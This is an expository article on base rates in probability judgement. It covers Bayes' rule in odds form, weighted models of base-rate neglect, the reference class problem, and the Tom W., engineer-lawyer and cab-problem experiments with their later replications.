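# Base rates in everyday probability judgements and the effect of out-of-date population figures

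## What a base rate is and how it enters a probability judgement

A base rate is the share of a population that has a given property, such as the percentage of students who study computer science or the percentage of adults who have diabetes. It serves as the starting estimate for an individual about whom nothing else is known. Base rates matter in many everyday judgements, including ones in which nobody mentions a number. Suppose that a student is neat, shy and likes science fiction. Whether the student is more likely to be studying computer science or education depends partly on how many people study each subject. The description brings a computer science student to mind more readily than a future teacher, but if education has far more students, it may well have more neat, shy science fiction readers too.

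The description is individual evidence, or information about the particular case, such as a personality sketch or a test result. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, made the same distinction between background information about how things usually are and diagnostic information about how they appear to be this time. She illustrated background information with a children's riddle, in which white sheep eat more grass than black sheep because there are more of them. Colour doesn't affect a sheep's appetite, so the base rate accounts for the whole difference.

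Psychologists took up the subject because people seemed to rely on individual evidence and forget base rates. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, the paper with the fictional student Tom W., Kahneman and Tversky (1972) proposed that people judge by representativeness, deciding how probable an outcome is by how well the case resembles its typical member. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the example of Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, who might be a librarian or a farmer. There are many more farmers than librarians, which should lower the chance that Steve is a librarian. But he resembles a librarian equally well whether a country has ten farmers per librarian or a hundred, so someone who goes by resemblance alone will give the same answer in both countries and be wrong in at least one.

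### Bayes' rule, in people and in odds

Bayes' rule is the formula for combining a base rate with evidence about an individual. In an imaginary city with 5,000 students, 100 study computer science, 900 study education and 4,000 study something else, so the base rates are 2% for computer science and 18% for education. The description "neat, shy and likes science fiction" fits 30 of the computer science students and 90 of the education students. If a student who fits the description is in one of these two fields, the chance that it is computer science is 30 out of 120, or 25%.

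The description fits computer science students three times as well as education students, but the student is still three times as likely to be studying education. Much of the difficulty people have with base rates comes from having to keep both facts in mind. Counts like these, which researchers call natural frequencies, seem to help. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review of research on such problems, reports general agreement that people benefit when a problem makes clear which groups are subsets of others.

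Odds make the same calculation shorter. The odds of one outcome against another are the ratio of their probabilities, so odds of 1 to 3 mean one case of the first for every three of the second. Before the description comes in, the odds of computer science against education are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. These are the prior odds. The description fits 30% of computer science students and 10% of education students, and dividing one percentage by the other gives 3. This number is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the individual evidence is under one outcome than under the other. Bayes' rule then reads:

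posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior odds, the odds after taking the description into account, are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, or 1 to 3, which is again a 25% chance of computer science. The formula gives the same result as counting because the 30 computer science students who fit are 30% of 100, and the 90 education students who fit are 10% of 900. The ratio of 30 to 90 is therefore the ratio of the percentages times the ratio of the group sizes. The 4,000 students in other fields don't affect the result because the question compares only two fields.

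The rule also applies to judgements that aren't about people or personality. Bar-Hillel applied it to a problem about a taxi in a hit-and-run accident. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, and a witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab was Green. The prior odds that the cab was Green are 15/85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17. This gives a 41% chance that the cab was Green, about half the 80% that the witness's accuracy might suggest.

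Under this rule, evidence that is equally common under both outcomes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds and a person should stay at the base rate. Strong enough evidence can overcome a base rate. In the imaginary city, computer science would become the better guess only if the description were more than nine times as common among computer science students as among education students. According to Kahneman and Tversky, statistical theory lets a person ignore the base rate only if that person expects to be infallible.

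### The weight on the base rate

People may use a base rate partly, so it helps to have a scale between full use and none. The economist David Grether supplied one when he restated the psychologists' claim as part of a more general model. The model is implicit in the statistical analysis that Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, carried out, and Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a long review of the field, writes it out in full:

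judged odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

The exponent d is the weight on the base rate. When c and d are both 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. A d below 1 is base-rate neglect, which means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. A d of 0 is complete neglect, because the prior odds raised to the power 0 equal 1 and have no effect on the result. With c held at 1, different values of d give the following results in the imaginary city.

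| Weight on the base rate | Prior odds after weighting | Judged odds of computer science against education | Judged chance of computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

An exponent of 0.5 is a square root, so the person in the middle row treats a field nine times as large as if it were three times as large. This person makes some allowance for education being the larger field but still ends up undecided between the two. The person in the bottom row answers as though the city had equal numbers of both kinds of student.

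The other exponent, c, measures how much weight a person gives the individual evidence, and it can be wrong independently of the weight on the prior odds. Benjamin takes an example from Ward Edwards, who pioneered this line of research in the 1960s. One urn holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and a second urn holds the reverse. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. The chance that they came from the mostly red urn is 97%, but according to Edwards most people's intuitive answer is around 70% or 80%. Since the two urns were equally likely to be picked, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the weight on them makes no difference. The error is therefore entirely in c, which is about 0.25 for an answer of 70% and 0.4 for an answer of 80%.

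Benjamin points out that a person can both neglect base rates and make too little of the evidence, because the two weights matter in absolute terms and not just relative to each other. Someone with c and d both at 0.5 balances the description and the base rate correctly, but in the imaginary city would still put the chance of computer science at about 37% instead of 25%. Giving both pieces of information too little weight moves the answer towards 50%.

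Researchers estimate the two weights by taking logarithms of the formula, which turns the exponents into the slopes of a linear equation, and then fitting an ordinary regression to people's answers. Benjamin uses the estimates only to describe how far answers depart from Bayes' rule. He does not treat c and d as constants of human psychology, and much of his review covers how they vary between kinds of problem. A weight of 0.5 measured in problems about poker chips may not be 0.5 in problems about students.

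### Neglecting a base rate and having a wrong one

So far everyone in the imaginary city has known the size of each field. Suppose instead that computer science has grown from 100 students to 300 while education has stayed at 900, and that the description still fits 30% of computer science students and 10% of education students. It now fits 90 students in each field, so the correct chance of computer science is 50%. In practice, a field that triples in size may also attract different students, which would change the likelihood ratio too.

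A person who knows Bayes' rule, gives the base rate its full weight and remembers the old numbers will answer 25%. This person's only mistake is using an out-of-date base rate, meaning one that was right for an earlier population but is now applied to the present one. A person who remembers the same old numbers but half-neglects the base rate will answer 50%, which happens to be correct.

That second result depends on the direction in which the numbers moved, but the arithmetic behind it is general. If the prior odds a person uses are wrong by some factor, the judged odds are wrong by that factor raised to the power d, the weight the person gives the base rate. Here the old prior odds are too low by a factor of 3, so the judged odds are too low by a factor of 3 at full weight and about 1.7 (the square root of 3) at a weight of 0.5, and are unaffected at a weight of 0. An out-of-date figure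 therefore does the most harm to people who use base rates properly. If computer science had shrunk instead, the two mistakes would have pushed the judgement in the same direction, and the person who half-neglects the base rate would have done worse than the person who gives it full weight.

The two mistakes also need different remedies. A newer figure doesn't help someone who ignores base rates. Advising someone with a badly out-of-date figure to take base rates more seriously can turn a roughly correct answer into a wrong one, as it would for the person above who partly neglects the base rate.

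*Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* (Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño, 2016) explains that a doctor making a diagnosis has to combine beliefs about how common each disease is with knowledge of which diseases cause which signs and symptoms. The two can be separate, so a doctor may know the symptoms perfectly but have a poor idea of how common the diseases are, or know how common they are but forget it when a patient presents with a textbook case.

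An observer who sees only the answer can't always tell these mistakes apart, though. An answer of "50%" could come from someone who gives full weight to prior odds of 1 to 3, or from someone who gives half weight to prior odds of 1 to 9. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by stating the base rate and assuming that participants start from it. *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* challenges that assumption. A person's prior probability is whatever they believe given everything they know beforehand, which need not equal the stated base rate. If people really do ignore base rates, it is odd to treat those base rates as their prior beliefs. I think the objection has force mainly where participants have their own ideas about the subject. They have many ideas about students, for example, but hardly any about which urn an experimenter picked.

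### One student, many populations

A single case can also have several accurate base rates. The population from which someone takes a base rate is the reference class, and every student belongs to many of them. Suppose the neat, shy student is a man at the city's technical college. The original 100 computer science students and 900 education students include 90 men and 180 men respectively, so among men the prior odds of computer science are 1 to 2. The technical college has 40 students in each field, so there the prior odds are 1 to 1. If the description is three times as common among computer science students as among education students in every one of these groups, the chance that he studies computer science is 25% judged against all students, 60% against men and 75% against students at the college.

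The best choice is usually the narrowest class, men at the technical college, if somebody has counted them. Often nobody has, or the class is so small that its percentages are unreliable, and the narrowest class of all contains only the student in question. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. People usually regard it as a problem for those who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations have versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. In ordinary life, where no one supplies a single relevant figure, people may be quite unsure which base rate to use.

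The choice of reference class also affects what counts as individual evidence. If the class is male students, the prior odds of computer science to education are 1 to 2. If the class is students of both sexes, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the student's sex counts as evidence. Men make up 90% of the computer science students and 20% of the education students, so the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and the odds are again 1 to 2 (4.5 × 1/9 = 1/2). Either method is correct, but combining them counts the student's sex twice and gives odds of 9 to 4 in favour of computer science.

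The students of 1973 and the students of 2026 are different reference classes, even at the same university and in the same subjects. A student enrolled today belongs to only one of them, so the choice is easier than between men and the technical college. But people may not know which year's students a figure they remember describes.

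## Experiments with personality descriptions

Much of the evidence for base-rate neglect comes from experiments in which people read a short description of somebody and judged what that person did or studied. Kahneman and Tversky wrote the best-known description, the sketch of Tom W., and published the results in 1973 together with an experiment about engineers and lawyers. People judging Tom W. had to rely on their own idea of the base rates, while those judging the engineers and lawyers were given exact figures.

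### Tom W.

Tom W. is highly intelligent but not very creative. He likes order and tidy systems, and his writing is dull apart from some corny puns and flashes of science fiction. He has little sympathy for other people and doesn't enjoy their company, though he has a deep moral sense.

Three groups each answered a different question. A group of 69 did not see the sketch and guessed the percentage of first-year US graduate students enrolled in each of nine fields. Another 65 read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom W. was to the typical student in each. (A 1972 version of the paper reverses these two group sizes.) A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying them now. The researchers told this group that a psychologist had written the sketch during Tom's final year of high school, based on projective tests, in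 which a psychologist interprets someone's responses to ambiguous material such as inkblots.

The table gives the averages for each field, with the largest field first. A rank of 1 means most similar or most likely.

| Field of graduate study | Estimated share of students | Average rank for similarity | Average rank for likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
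| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The likelihood ranking is almost the same as the similarity ranking, with a correlation of 0.97. Its correlation with the estimated shares is −0.65, so the graduate students tended to think Tom W. more likely to be in the smaller fields. Tom W. resembles students in small fields such as computer science, so the similarity ranking also has a negative correlation with field size, of about −0.6 by the averages in the table. The negative sign is therefore weaker evidence against the graduate students than the fact that their likelihood ranking was no closer to the base rates than the similarity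 ranking was. Someone who made a modest allowance for field size would have ranked humanities and education a little higher for likelihood than for similarity, but the graduate students ranked it lower, at an average of 7.6 for likelihood and 7.2 for similarity.

More than 95% of the graduate students thought Tom W. more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, although the estimated shares of students in those fields were 7% and 20%. They weren't necessarily wrong. Under Bayes' rule, computer science is the better guess if people who fit the sketch are more than about three times as common among computer science students as among students of humanities and education. It isn't absurd to believe this of a sketch that reads like a caricature of a programmer.

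To show that ignoring the sizes of the fields was a mistake, Kahneman and Tversky used the graduate students' own opinion of such sketches. After the ranking task, they asked the students how often a first guess among the nine fields would be correct with different kinds of information. The median answer was 23% for projective tests and 53% for high school seniors' own reports of their interests and plans. By the estimated shares, always guessing the largest field would be right 20% of the time, so the students thought projective tests were hardly better than no information about the individual. The argument has a gap, because a method that is poor on average could still occasionally produce an unusually revealing sketch. But people who trusted the tests so little should have ranked the larger fields somewhat higher, and their rankings show no sign of this.

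The 1972 version also includes a follow-up designed to provoke doubts about the sketch. The researchers told the same graduate students that Tom W. was at a school of education, training to teach children with disabilities, and asked for a theory to explain how his personality fitted his choice of career. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate. Most pointed to his competence or his moral sense, or offered psychodynamic explanations such as a need to deal with inferiors. The wording of the question may have encouraged this, since it takes Tom's personality for granted, but the students had just rated the source of the sketch as nearly worthless.

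### Whether people knew the base rates

The graduate students received no figures for how many people study each subject. Some textbook accounts say they did, perhaps because participants in the experiment with engineers and lawyers were given such figures. One objection is therefore that people can't neglect a rate they don't know. Someone who has no idea which fields are large should give all nine the same prior probability, and Bayes' rule then ranks the fields by the sketch alone.

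The 69 participants' average estimates ranged from 3% for library science to 20% for humanities and education, so people had at least a rough shared idea of which fields were large. But these participants were paid volunteers recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, while the rankings came from psychology graduate students at three major universities, who probably knew more about graduate enrolment. A group's average can also be much better than most of its members' guesses.

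A second study in the same paper is a better test. Kahneman and Tversky gave 105 participants sketches of five boys, supposedly written by a counsellor who had interviewed the boys in ninth grade. Participants were told that the five had been picked at random from boys in the original research who were now first-year graduate students. They ranked the nine fields for each boy, then did the same for a student called Don, about whom they learned only that he had taken part in the original research and was now a first-year graduate student.

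For Don, the average ranking correlated 0.74 with the estimated shares. For the five boys, the correlation with the estimated shares ranged from −0.35 to 0.62, depending on whether the field each boy resembled was small or large, while the correlation with similarity was between 0.88 and 0.96. So the same people who seemed to ignore the sizes of the fields for the five boys knew those sizes well enough to use them for Don.

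This answers the simple form of the objection, but a weaker form still holds, because people can know that education is a big field without knowing how big it is. The estimates put humanities and education at about three times the size of computer science, and according to Kahneman and Tversky the actual odds were considerably higher. A graduate student who held the typical belief and gave it full weight would therefore still have rated computer science too highly. In the Tom W. problem, neglecting the base rate and using an inaccurate one both lead people to overestimate the probability of computer science.

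The study of the five boys also tested what happens when people have reason to distrust a description. The researchers told 55 of the participants that students like them made correct predictions from such sketches in about 55% of cases, and told the other 50 that the figure was about 27%. Under Bayes' rule, less reliable sketches should bring the rankings closer to the base rates. The group given the lower figure was less confident, putting the average chance that their first choice was correct at 56%, compared with 70% in the other group, though both estimates were well above the success rates the groups had been told. But their rankings were hardly any closer to the base rates. The average correlation between an individual's rankings and the base rates was 0.16 in this group and 0.13 in the other, a difference well within chance.

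### Engineers and lawyers

The engineer-lawyer experiment gave participants the base rates, so they did not need to know them beforehand. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 participants that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. Another 86 participants were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. The researchers offered a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel.

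One description was of Jack, a married 45-year-old with four children who is conservative, careful and ambitious. He has no interest in political or social issues and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

Nobody knows how much more common such a description is among engineers than among lawyers, so nobody can say what the right answer for Jack is. The experiment gets around this by comparing the two groups. By Bayes' rule, each group's posterior odds should equal the likelihood ratio times its prior odds. The likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, because they read the same description. The prior odds are 70/30 in one group and 30/70 in the other. Dividing one group's posterior odds by the other's makes the likelihood ratio cancel out, which leaves

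(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 49/9 ≈ 5.44

Whatever Jack's description suggests about his job, the odds that he is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the group with 70 engineers as in the group with 30. For example, if people who believe there are 30 engineers give him a 50% chance of being one, people who believe there are 70 should give him about 84%.

Averaged over the five descriptions, participants put the probability that the person was an engineer at 50% in the group with 30 engineers and only 55% in the group with 70. The difference was statistically significant, so they didn't ignore the base rate completely, but for every description the median answers were closer to no difference than to the difference that Bayes' rule requires.

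At the end, participants judged a man they knew only to have been drawn at random from the sample. The median answers in the two groups were 30% and 70%, which matched the base rates. The contrast with their answers about a man called Dick is the oddest result in the paper. Dick is 30, married without children, able, highly motivated, and popular with his colleagues. The researchers wrote this description to be uninformative about whether he is an engineer or a lawyer, and participants seemed to agree that it was, since the median answer was 50% in both groups. But a description with no bearing on the question has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the answers should have stayed at the base rates.

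Kahneman and Tversky thought that people would take base rates into account in some problems. They expected very high or low base rates to have some effect even when people have clear stereotypes. They also expected base rates to matter when the outcome depends on a cut-off on a scale, such as whether a student wins a fellowship, because the percentage of students who win helps to define how good a winner has to be.

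### A modern repeat and the implied weights

The same comparison between groups gives an estimate of the weight people put on the base rate. If they raise the prior odds to the power d, where d is 1 for full use of the base rate and 0 for complete neglect, their judged odds should differ between the two groups by a factor of 5.44 to the power d. The weight they give to the description cancels out, as the likelihood ratio did. The average answers in 1973 were 50% and 55%, which correspond to odds of 1 and 1.22. Since 5.44 to the power 0.12 is 1.22, the implied weight on the base rate is about 0.1.

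A much larger experiment in 2025 gave a higher figure. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions. It was created mainly to test how well language models imitate individual people. The questions included the engineer problem with Jack's description, and each participant saw only one of the two base rates. On average, participants put the probability that Jack was an engineer at 52% with 30 engineers and 68% with 70. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, the averages were 52% and 71%.

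Toubia and colleagues report that the base-rate result was the only one of their eleven comparisons between groups that failed to replicate. They tested the prediction that the base rate makes no difference at all, which is stricter than the original result, since the original participants' answers moved by 5 points. The participants of 2025 still fell well short of Bayes' rule. Having answered 52% with 30 engineers, they should have answered about 86% with 70, but they moved only about half that distance. The implied weight on the base rate is about 0.4 on the first occasion and nearly 0.5 on the second.

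These weights are approximate because they come from average answers, which can make people seem to neglect base rates more than they do. Suppose that one sketch is nine times as common among engineers as among lawyers and another is nine times as common among lawyers. Someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly would give the two people described a 79% and a 5% chance of being engineers if there are 30 engineers, and 95% and 21% if there are 70. The averages are 42% and 58%, which imply a weight of 0.38 for someone whose real weight is 1. The 1973 figure combines answers to five descriptions, so averaging may distort it badly. The 2025 figure is for Jack alone, but people differ in how strongly they think Jack resembles an engineer, which has a similar though probably smaller effect. The gap between 0.1 and 0.4 is therefore not good evidence of a change in how Americans think.

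The 1973 result for Dick doesn't have this problem, since it concerns one description and the median didn't move at all. Participants in 1973 do seem to have neglected the base rate heavily, but the larger experiment makes it doubtful that such heavy neglect is the normal result.

If people judged purely by how well Jack resembles an engineer, the weight on the base rate would be 0, so a weight of 0.4 means that representativeness can't be the whole explanation. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, complained that the idea is too vague to be proved wrong. Psychologists attribute base-rate neglect to representativeness, but when people give the base rate too much weight, they can just as easily attribute that to anchoring. He was answering the claim that researchers can measure representativeness by experiment and so needn't define it in advance. In the Tom W. study,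 for example, 65 people rated similarity separately, so the likelihood ranking could have turned out differently from theirs. The engineer study has no such separate measurement, so the complaint has more force there.

In a further replication now under way, Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, planned to repeat all seven studies in the 1973 paper, with a close copy of the engineer problem and looser versions of Tom W. and the five boys. Their target was 800 paid participants from the online platform Prolific. The study is a registered report, so reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect data. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, accepted the plan in May 2024 for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which organises such reviews. No results appear to have come out by December 2026.

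The reviewers' main worry was that every participant would work through all of the studies. One of them, Naseem Dillman-Hasso, argued that doing several prediction problems in a row could teach people to do better on the later ones, and that people on Prolific already have a lot of practice. In a sample from his own research, the median participant had completed 1,719 studies. He dropped the objection after the researchers presented evidence from earlier work, though he still disliked the design. Another reviewer, Peter White, suggested separately analysing the answers to whichever study each person saw first. The worry about practised participants also applies to the 2025 result, because Toubia and colleagues recruited on Prolific too. If people there have already seen the engineer problem or a similar one, they may use base rates more than the general public does.

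### Doubts about the random draw

The calculation of 5.44 assumes that the descriptions were drawn at random from the 100. If they weren't, the numbers of engineers and lawyers in the 100 have no bearing on whether Jack is an engineer. The participants may have suspected that the researchers had chosen or invented the descriptions to make the experiment interesting. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, point out that researchers in this line of work did write the descriptions themselves, to match a stereotype or to match none.

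Participants who doubt that the descriptions were drawn at random can look exactly as if they are neglecting the base rate. Suppose a participant thinks it equally likely that the researchers drew the descriptions at random and that they picked equal numbers of engineers and lawyers. Before reading about Jack, the participant should put the chance of an engineer at 40% if the stated number is 30, halfway between 30% and 50%, and at 60% if the stated number is 70. The prior odds then differ between the groups by a factor of 2.25 instead of 5.44. A participant who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to these odds will seem to give the base rate a weight of about 0.48, which is close to the figures from 2025. To produce the 1973 weight of 0.12, participants would have to think there was only about one chance in eight that the draw was random. That is a lot of doubt, though the true weight in 1973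 may have been higher than 0.12.

Participants may have disbelieved what they were told about the five descriptions, even though they answered correctly for the man they knew nothing about. For that question they only had to suppose that he was picked at random from the sample, so their correct answers show only that they understood the figures.

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the idea with 97 students at the University of Constance in West Germany. About half of them read the original story, with six descriptions in place of five, and were only told that the choice was random. The others drew the descriptions themselves. The experimenter showed each of them ten sheets of paper, three marked E for engineer and seven marked L for lawyer, or the reverse, then folded the sheets, put them in an urn and shook them. The student drew one sheet and read the description on it without seeing the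 letter. All ten sheets in an urn carried the same description, so that everyone judged the same six people. The students couldn't notice this because they drew from each urn only once.

In the group that only read about a random choice, the average answers were 9.8 points apart, about twice the gap in the original. In the group that drew, they were 17.3 points apart. The table lists these results with the others, with the weights calculated from the averages as before.

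| Experiment | Description | Average answer, 30% engineers | Average answer, 70% engineers | Implied weight on the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky | Five descriptions | 50% | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, students read about the draw | Six descriptions | 46.8% | 56.6% | 0.23 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, students drew | Six descriptions | 43.9% | 61.2% | 0.41 |
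| Gigerenzer and colleagues, students read about the draw | Jack | 71.4% | 81.3% | 0.33 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, students drew | Jack | 64.4% | 79.5% | 0.45 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first answer | Jack | 52.2% | 68.0% | 0.39 |
| Toubia and colleagues, four weeks later | Jack | 52.4% | 70.7% | 0.46 |

Gigerenzer and colleagues also calculated an index on which 0 is complete neglect of the base rate and 1 is what Bayes' rule predicts. They worked out the prediction for each description from each student's own answers, which avoids most of the distortion that comes from averaging. Students who read about the draw scored 0.35, and those who did the drawing themselves scored 0.63. Drawing had its largest effect on judgements of Dick. Students who read about the draw put his chance of being an engineer at 60% and 61% under the two base rates, so the base rate made almost no difference,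 as in 1973. Students who drew gave 56% and 73%.

It isn't clear that trust in the draw made the difference. Students who drew took part one at a time, while the others worked in small groups, and handling ten marked sheets must make the proportions harder to overlook than reading them in a story does. Gigerenzer and colleagues expected the drawing to work partly by directing attention to the base rate, and they concede that nobody had asked participants in the earlier studies whether they were suspicious. With about 24 students in each group, the exact sizes of the effects are also uncertain. The experiment does show that how much people neglect the base rate depends on the procedure. The base rate had nearly twice as much effect on the students who drew as on a separate group who only read about a draw, although the arithmetic was the same for both.

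A participant who thinks the draw was a sham has good reason to ignore the base rate, but one who thinks the description is unreliable should rely on the base rate more. The graduate students' low opinion of projective tests therefore makes their rankings of Tom W. harder to defend, and so does the fact that the low success rate did not change the rankings of the five boys. Suspicion is a good defence of the people who judged Jack and Dick only if they doubted how the researchers chose the two men.

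Some critics go further and question whether a single right answer exists. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued that the supposedly correct answers follow from one narrow version of Bayesian statistics. Many statisticians are frequentists, who take probabilities to be about how often things happen in the long run. On their view the probability that Jack himself is an engineer has no meaning, so no answer to the question can violate probability theory. This would excuse the participants, but it would also make the question pointless. Van Dijk's master's thesis on the dispute, *An Evaluation of Gigerenzer's Criticism* (2016), repeats a reply by the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop. They noted that Gigerenzer has himself published a method for improving people's Bayesian reasoning, although there would be nothing to improve if such reasoning made no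 sense.

Van Dijk concludes that Gigerenzer came closer to the heart of the criticism when he objected to applying a rule without looking at the content of the problem, and that the frequentist argument was never central to it. A practising statistician decides what to assume about a situation before building a model, and participants may do something similar when they wonder where a description came from. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, a comment on a review of the base-rate literature, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1996) wrote that the review paid too little attention to a related distinction, between requiring people to set their probability equal to a base rate and merely permitting it. Someone who hears that 30 of 100 people are engineers may reasonably answer 30% for a man they know nothing about, but whether they must do so depends on what else they believe about how he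 was selected.

Ordinary life seldom involves a random draw. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of meeting a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party and guessing his profession. The national share of men in each profession would be a poor starting point, because a dean's guests aren't a random sample of the country. In the terms of the previous section, the nation is the wrong reference class. A similar argument might justify the graduate students' rankings, since the researchers didn't explain in the question how they chose Tom W. For the five boys, however, Kahneman and Tversky said the choice was random, and the rankings followed similarity just as closely. The missing information therefore can't explain the Tom W. result unless people who were told the choice was random didn't believe it.

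## Experiments on when people use base rates

In the engineer problem, the weight people gave the base rate ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 0.5, depending on the procedure. Much of the later research has tested what raises or lowers this weight, mostly with problems that state every number. The accuracy of a witness or a medical test gives the likelihood ratio, which was unknown for the description of Jack, so researchers can compare each answer with a correct one.

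### The cab problem

The standard example is the cab problem, the taxi accident described earlier. In the city, 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab in the accident was Green.

If there were 100 such accidents, and each company's cabs had accidents in proportion to their numbers, Green cabs would cause 15 and the witness would recognise 12 of them. Blue cabs would cause the other 85, and the witness would mistake 17 of those for Green. The witness would therefore say "Green" 29 times and be right in 12 of those cases, or 41%.

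Bar-Hillel gave her problems mainly to applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who answered them during their entrance exams and so had reason to try. Of the 52 people given the cab problem, 36% answered 80%, the median answer, and only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%. She and other researchers also tested variations on about 350 people. They put the witness before the base rate, had the witness name the larger company, changed the base rate to 60% or 50%, and replaced the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs". The median answer still matched the witness's accuracy, regardless of the base rate.

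The witness recognises a Green cab as Green, and a Blue cab as Blue, 80% of the time. How often a report of "Green" is correct also depends on how many Blue cabs there are to mistake for Green ones. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* reproduces a fuller wording of the problem, in which the court tested the witness on equal numbers of Green and Blue cabs. In that sample, a report of either colour would be right 80% of the time. Someone who answers 80% because the witness is right 80% of the time is in effect using the court's base rate of 50% instead of the city's 15%. The mistake resembles using an out-of-date figure, since the answer is correct for a different population.

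The argument about the witness can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistake in problems without a witness. In another of Bar-Hillel's problems, 80% of young adults are married, and the suicide rate is three times as high among single young adults as among married ones. The question is how many of 100 young adults who died by suicide were single. The odds that any one of them was single are 3 × 20/80, or 3 to 4, so the answer is about 43. The median answer from 37 people was 75, which would be correct only if there were as many single young adults as married ones.

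### Base rates that seem relevant

Bar-Hillel concluded that people leave out base rates because they think they should. In her account, people rank information by how relevant it seems, base their answer on the more relevant piece, and combine two pieces only if both seem equally relevant. Lyon and Slovic, whose experiment she describes, gave people arguments that only the base rate mattered in the cab problem, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the witness alone, even though the correct argument was one of the options.

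People can combine two uncertain pieces of information of the same kind. Bar-Hillel added a second witness, who was right 70% of the time and said that the cab was Blue. Of 27 people, 14 put the chance of a Green cab at 55%, halfway between the 80% and 30% that the two witnesses suggest separately, and all but one answered between 50% and 60%. They had combined the witnesses' reports but ignored the base rate, which, when included, gives a chance of 23%. When both witnesses said "Green", 24 of 29 people answered 75%, again the midpoint, although two witnesses who agree should be stronger evidence than either alone.

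If relevance matters, people should be more likely to use a base rate when it seems more relevant. Bar-Hillel tested this with a pumping station that has two identical motors. Motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that identifies the faulty motor correctly 80% of the time indicates B. The numbers are the same as in the cab problem, so the chance that B is at fault is again 41%. The median answer from 39 people was 40%. Here the base rate seems to describe the motors themselves, since a motor that keeps breaking down is probably in bad condition.

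In another version, she made the individual evidence seem less relevant. Nobody saw the cab's colour, but the injured pedestrian heard an intercom, and 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have one. The likelihood ratio is 4, as it was for the witness, but the median answer was 48%. The table gives the weight on the base rate that each median implies, assuming people gave the other evidence full weight.

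| Problem | What the base rate describes | Correct answer | Median answer | Implied weight on the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cab, with a witness | Share of cabs | 41% | 80% | 0 |
| Suicides | Share of young adults who are single | 43% | 75% | 0 |
| Cab, with an intercom | Share of cabs | 41% | 48% | 0.8 |
| Motors | Share of past breakdowns | 41% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Four more problems like the motors | Differs by story | 41% | 38% to 75% | 1.1 to 0.2 |

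The last row shows that people can answer badly even when the base rate sounds relevant. The four problems had the same numbers and form as the motors problem but different stories, and answers to one of them were almost as bad as those to the original cab problem. Even for the motors problem, the median of 40% doesn't mean that people calculated correctly. Their answers varied widely, and the most common was 15%, the base rate by itself.

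People may also have a good reason to use the base rate for the motors and distrust it for the cabs. The motor figures are shares of breakdowns, which is the right reference class for explaining a breakdown. The cab figures are shares of cabs, which equal the shares of accidents only if both companies' drivers are equally careful. Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, point out that drivers for a small company might have less training, or be more likely to flee because they can't afford higher insurance premiums. Someone who thinks so could disregard the share of cabs without error. This is unlikely to explain most of the answers of 80%, though, because it would have to raise the chance of a Green cab from 15% to 50% before the witness's report is considered. For that, the Green company's cabs would need to be more than five times as likely as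 the Blue company's to be in such an accident.

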